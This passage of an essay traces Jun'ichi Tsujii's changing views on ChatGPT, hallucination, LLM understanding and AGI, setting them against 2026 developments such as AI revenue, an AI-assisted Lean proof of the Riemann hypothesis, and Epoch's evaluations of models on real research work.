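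Japan has gained less than he hoped, at least in general models. CRDS describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China, and Japanese language models as medium-sized followers. One of the earlier large projects, by LINE and the Korean company NAVER, had reached 82 billion parameters in 2022, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion two years earlier.

### Has the third boom ended in a winter?

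CRDS says that the third boom passed into a fourth around 2022 without a period of disillusionment. But it also places generative AI in "generation 3.5", because generative AI applies the third boom's deep-learning principles on a far larger scale. One could as well say that the third boom never stopped. Either way, Tsujii was right in 2017 that AI would not collapse as it had before, but the steady phase he described did not last, and after ChatGPT expectations rose higher than ever.

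CRDS's report goes only to the start of 2025, and AI use has kept growing since then. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures that a quarter of American businesses use AI. Revenue has risen faster than forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July, whereas skilled forecasters had predicted $90 billion by December.

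The benefit to companies that buy AI is less clear. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than before.

Investors have become nervous. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to doubts about financing and returns, and to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. None of these concerns was that the technology had stopped working or improving. Four days later Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported a score of 41.3% on a test that uses real paid freelance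 projects. The best system a year earlier scored 2.5%.

So there was no AI winter by early December 2026, if a winter means reduced funding and interest. A fall in share prices could still help cause one, because training the largest models takes a great deal of outside money, which investors can withdraw even while the models are improving. By Terano's account, expert systems in Japan lost funding in much the same way when the bubble economy collapsed.

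## Tsujii on ChatGPT and AGI, from "hype" to "understanding"

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Tsujii wrote about it in three successive yearbook essays. In 2023 he dismissed talk of superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as hype. He also denied that there was any understanding in large language models (LLMs), the networks behind ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next piece of text. By 2025 he was writing that LLMs do show understanding. Searches found no 2026 essay, so the 2025 one is his latest known statement.

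### The case for "hype"

In 2023 Tsujii used "AGI" for OpenAI's stated goal, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. He thought it was hype when some commentators saw ChatGPT as the first step towards AGI, and then towards machines that surpass people and the "singularity" that Ray Kurzweil predicts. His argument starts from what an LLM learns.

Given the words "the capital of England is", a language model rates "London" as a more probable continuation than "Paris" or "Tokyo". ChatGPT's network, a transformer, makes such predictions using self-attention, which picks out the relevant parts of the preceding text, however far back they are. This lets the model continue a long conversation as naturally as a sentence.

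But natural text may be false. "X is the president of company Y" sounds natural because companies have presidents, even if X isn't the president of this one. "Drug X is effective against disease Z" sounds just as natural, and a mistake there could hurt someone. A model can learn natural language even from unreliable web pages. Tsujii thinks models hallucinate, producing fluent but false text, because they have learned only what sounds natural, while people use them as a store of knowledge.

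Tsujii says ChatGPT seems generally intelligent because it follows written instructions, and language can describe a task in any field. He explains that OpenAI trained it to behave this way. The company gave the model examples of good answers, then had people compare its outputs and adjusted it towards the ones they preferred. He cites a report that users were more satisfied with a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained this way than with one of 175 billion without this training.

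Finally, Tsujii calls text a "shadow world", the written record of what people have understood by studying the world. An LLM manipulates this shadow without deliberately selecting what to use. He writes that it cannot examine whether a text is true or judge its value, so it cannot create new knowledge based on its own judgement.

The account of hallucination is convincing. The point about training is weaker, because people also learn to follow instructions and nobody concludes from this that people don't understand them. Tsujii also reports that a very large model, given a worked solution to an arithmetic problem in the prompt, can generalise the procedure and solve similar problems, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. This ability reportedly appears only above about 100 billion parameters, and he says that nobody had explained why, so he had little basis for being sure what such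 models could not do.

### Present harms and a checked store of knowledge

Tsujii also wrote that the harm ChatGPT might do was a problem for the people using it as a tool, and that society should look for social and technical solutions instead of "escaping" into hype about the singularity. The harms he discussed included false information, the reproduction of personal data or copyrighted text, and bias among the people who rate a model's answers.

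This is a fair complaint about vague predictions, but researchers can worry about future systems without neglecting present ones. Training a model to behave as people want, for example, is relevant to both. Tsujii himself began his 2024 essay by noting that people increasingly recognize that AI rivals nuclear technology in potential and danger.

His technical remedy was to store knowledge outside the LLM. He was working on e-Vita, a joint European and Japanese project to build a system that gives older people health advice through conversation. The system takes its information only from guidelines issued by bodies such as the World Health Organization and Harvard Medical School. ChatGPT puts that information into natural language and shortens long explanations. Tsujii reports good results but gives no figures. He expected companies to do the same with their internal documents, and many developers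 now use a version of this method, called retrieval-augmented generation.

The remedy helps when someone has already checked the documents, but it cannot remove every error because the model still has to restate what it finds. Tsujii acknowledges a similar problem in 2024, writing that ChatGPT's summaries of scientific papers often contain mistakes that specialists recognise, and that people should check the important summaries.

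### General-purpose but passive

In *Human-Centered AI*, Tsujii (2024) calls ChatGPT an AGI. His view of the hype had not changed, but he was now using the term for any existing system that handles many kinds of task, as opposed to one built for a single task.

The distinction mattered because he was writing about how society should accept AI. In 2019 he had represented the Science Council of Japan at a meeting in Paris to prepare for that year's G7 summit, where "human-centred AI" was a central theme. Regulators can usually work out whom a single-purpose system will affect, but they can't do this for ChatGPT because people with different values and aims use it for many different purposes.

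Tsujii rejects two opposite views of such systems. Some people think ChatGPT's judgements are more rational than a person's because it draws on far more text than anyone could read. He again replies that it hallucinates. Others think AI is so flawed that humans must manage it. He objects that they tacitly assume people have sound judgement and good values, when people look for information that confirms what they already believe and ignore warnings of disaster. He suspects that Christianity has encouraged Europeans and Americans to place humans above everything else. In the e-Vita conversations, older Japanese people tended to treat the robot as a partner, telling it what they had done and hoping for praise.

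His own criticism is that ChatGPT is "passive", meaning that it accepts its training text without examining whether the text is true or ethical. As evidence, he points out that developers have to remove unsuitable text before training, train the model to match human values, filter its output and attach checked documents. These measures show that developers can't rely on the model's judgement, but it could still have some, just as reporters whose work is fact-checked can still tell true from false.

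Tsujii concluded that people and AI, both imperfect, should compensate for each other's weaknesses. He therefore wanted regulators to consider the risks AI could reduce as well as those it creates, and thought the European Union's AI Act focused too much on the second kind. He was also uneasy about who chooses a model's values. He wrote that no single organisation should impose its choice and that society needs some way to reach a broader consensus.

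### Three tests of understanding

The change came in the 2025 essay, where Tsujii considers LLMs from the perspective of machine translation. He recalls that researchers in "the previous AI boom" proposed translation based on understanding, but the field judged it technically impossible and forgot about it. He presumably means the second boom, which he associates with knowledge representation in his timeline. Afterwards the idea was almost taboo, and even the first neural translation systems were not based on understanding.

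Tsujii now writes that LLMs have shown that they can understand. By this he means that they hold vast knowledge about situations in a somewhat abstract form and can apply it to the particular situation a text describes. He calls this ability fundamental to human intelligence and says it had been extremely hard to build. To illustrate it, he tried some translations on his usual LLM, which he does not name.

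He first asked the model to translate into English a Japanese sentence about turning off a lamp. The sentence located the lamp relative to a table with the word *ue*, which can mean either "on" or "above", and the model chose "on". When he added that the lamp was hanging from the ceiling, it switched to "above". He asked why, and it explained the general difference between the two English words and then applied it to this lamp.

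The next test used *yamenasai*, roughly "stop it". In one version a mother says it to a small child teasing a puppy, and in the other a teacher says it to pupils chatting in class. The model offered different translations for each, some of which mentioned the dog or the talking, and commented on how urgent or stern the translations sounded.

The last was a story in which men break into a house where women live. In one version "they" take the money and leave, and in the other "they" call the police. Japanese can use different words for a group of men and a group of women, so the translator has to decide who "they" are. The model translated "they" as the men in the first version and as the women in the second. When Tsujii asked it to improve the confusing English, it correctly replaced each "they" with "the women" or "the intruders". He takes the word "intruders", which was not in the original,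 as a sign that the model has formed a fairly good internal version of the concepts that human language expresses.

### What the tests can show

A few informal trials can show that a model sometimes does something earlier translation systems could not, but not how often it fails, especially when the person judging the answers also chose the examples. The model's explanation of "above" is not good evidence of how it chose the word either, since it may have produced the explanation afterwards.

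In the break-in story, the thieves are men and the victims are women, so a model that merely associated burglary with men would give the right answers. Swapping the sexes would test this. The rewritten story is stronger evidence because the model had to keep track of both groups over several sentences.

The lamp test also suggests that LLMs are much better at using a relevant fact than at noticing that they need one. This limitation is important in Tsujii's own theory, since he recalls arguing in an old paper that a translation system should ask the writer for information missing from the original. In the lamp test, the model assumed the usual arrangement instead of asking where the lamp was, and corrected itself only after Tsujii supplied the missing fact. The same thing happened on a much larger scale in the 2026 translation benchmark, where models did far better once people had told them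 what to watch for.

People still disagree about whether any of this should be called "understanding". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do, and how researchers could measure machine cognition better. Tsujii's definition avoids part of this dispute, because a machine could apply knowledge to a situation without doing it the way people do.

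### What he withdrew and what he kept

In his 2025 essay, Tsujii clearly gives up his earlier claim that LLMs lack understanding, though he does not mention having made it. In 2023 he had said that ChatGPT only looked as if it understood and had attributed its behaviour to training, but in the essay he treats similar behaviour as evidence of a general intellectual ability.

The reversal is smaller than it looks because Tsujii had changed what he meant by "understanding". In 2023 he linked it to judging a text's truth and value. A model could pass all three of his translation tests without being able to judge either. In 2025 he does not say that LLMs can judge truth, or retract his explanation of hallucination or his criticism of their passivity.

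He also still held that language is cut off from the physical world. People perceive and interpret a situation before they put it into words, so the text a model receives already reflects human interpretation. A robot told to move an apple from a table to a shelf must connect the word "apple" with what its camera shows and work out which apple the speaker means. Tsujii therefore sees models that combine language with images, sound and action as the natural next step.

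Tsujii does not mention superintelligence in 2025, but that is no reason to think he had come to accept the idea. He did change his view on whether LLMs can create knowledge. In 2023 he denied that they could, but in 2025 he lists proposing new scientific hypotheses among their abilities.

### Can LLMs discover anything?

By the end of 2026, a result in mathematics had settled part of this question. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, limits how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude, according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

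A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier variant, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he also successfully checked all 175,187 files.

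So an LLM has helped create new knowledge, and Tsujii's 2023 claim is wrong if it means that LLMs can only rearrange what people already know. But he had added "based on its own judgement", and the proof is less decisive against that part of the claim. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the problem and guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

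The proof also separates knowing that something is true from understanding why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein's working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, runs to 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove in ordinary mathematical terms. This delay may be temporary. Human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026)

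Mathematics is also the field where Tsujii's "shadow world" objection matters least, since a proof needs no contact with the physical world and a program can check it. This resembles his remedy for hallucination, in which the LLM produces text and something outside it checks whether the text is true. Discovery has begun to spread beyond pure mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

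Models do less well when no program can check the answer. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch instead judged the work by the standards it applies to its staff.

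In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The two leading models had averaged 65% in the October round, according to Hong and colleagues. The tasks included planning research projects, and models had to gather context and use tools as Epoch's staff do. The result fits a narrower version of what Tsujii wrote in 2023, that people cannot yet rely on LLMs for work that depends on the model's own judgement. But an average score doesn't show that poor judgement held the models back, and this is one organisation's view of its own work.

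### The case for AGI soon

People who expect AGI soon can point to Tsujii's own record. In 2023, after fifty years of working on language processing, he listed understanding and the creation of knowledge among the things LLMs could not do. Within two years he conceded that they could understand, and the Riemann proof has made much of his claim about creating knowledge out of date. Anyone who now names judgement or originality as the missing ability may be repeating his mistake.

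They can add that one kind of system has made all these gains. The model that contributed to the Riemann proof is a version of a general chatbot, and related models translate, write programs and complete a growing share of paid freelance projects. If such systems also become good at AI research, they could speed up the development of their successors. They can argue all this without settling what understanding is.

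In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. By that measure he considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but he says simple errors and hallucinations are no longer the main problem. That weakens Tsujii's 2023 argument, which relied heavily on hallucination.

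Tsujii's essays support a partial reply. He would probably accept that LLMs have a general ability, since he says so in 2025. But he treats it as an open research question how far that ability explains their success in programming, mathematics and science, and whether training in those subjects improves it. Until researchers know, success in mathematics is uncertain evidence of what models will do elsewhere. He could also point out that Mollick's definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and so most jobs, whereas the AGI that Tsujii called hype in 2023 was meant to be as broad as human intelligence. In the three essays, he doesn't forecast when AGI might arrive or answer the argument that AI could speed up its own development.
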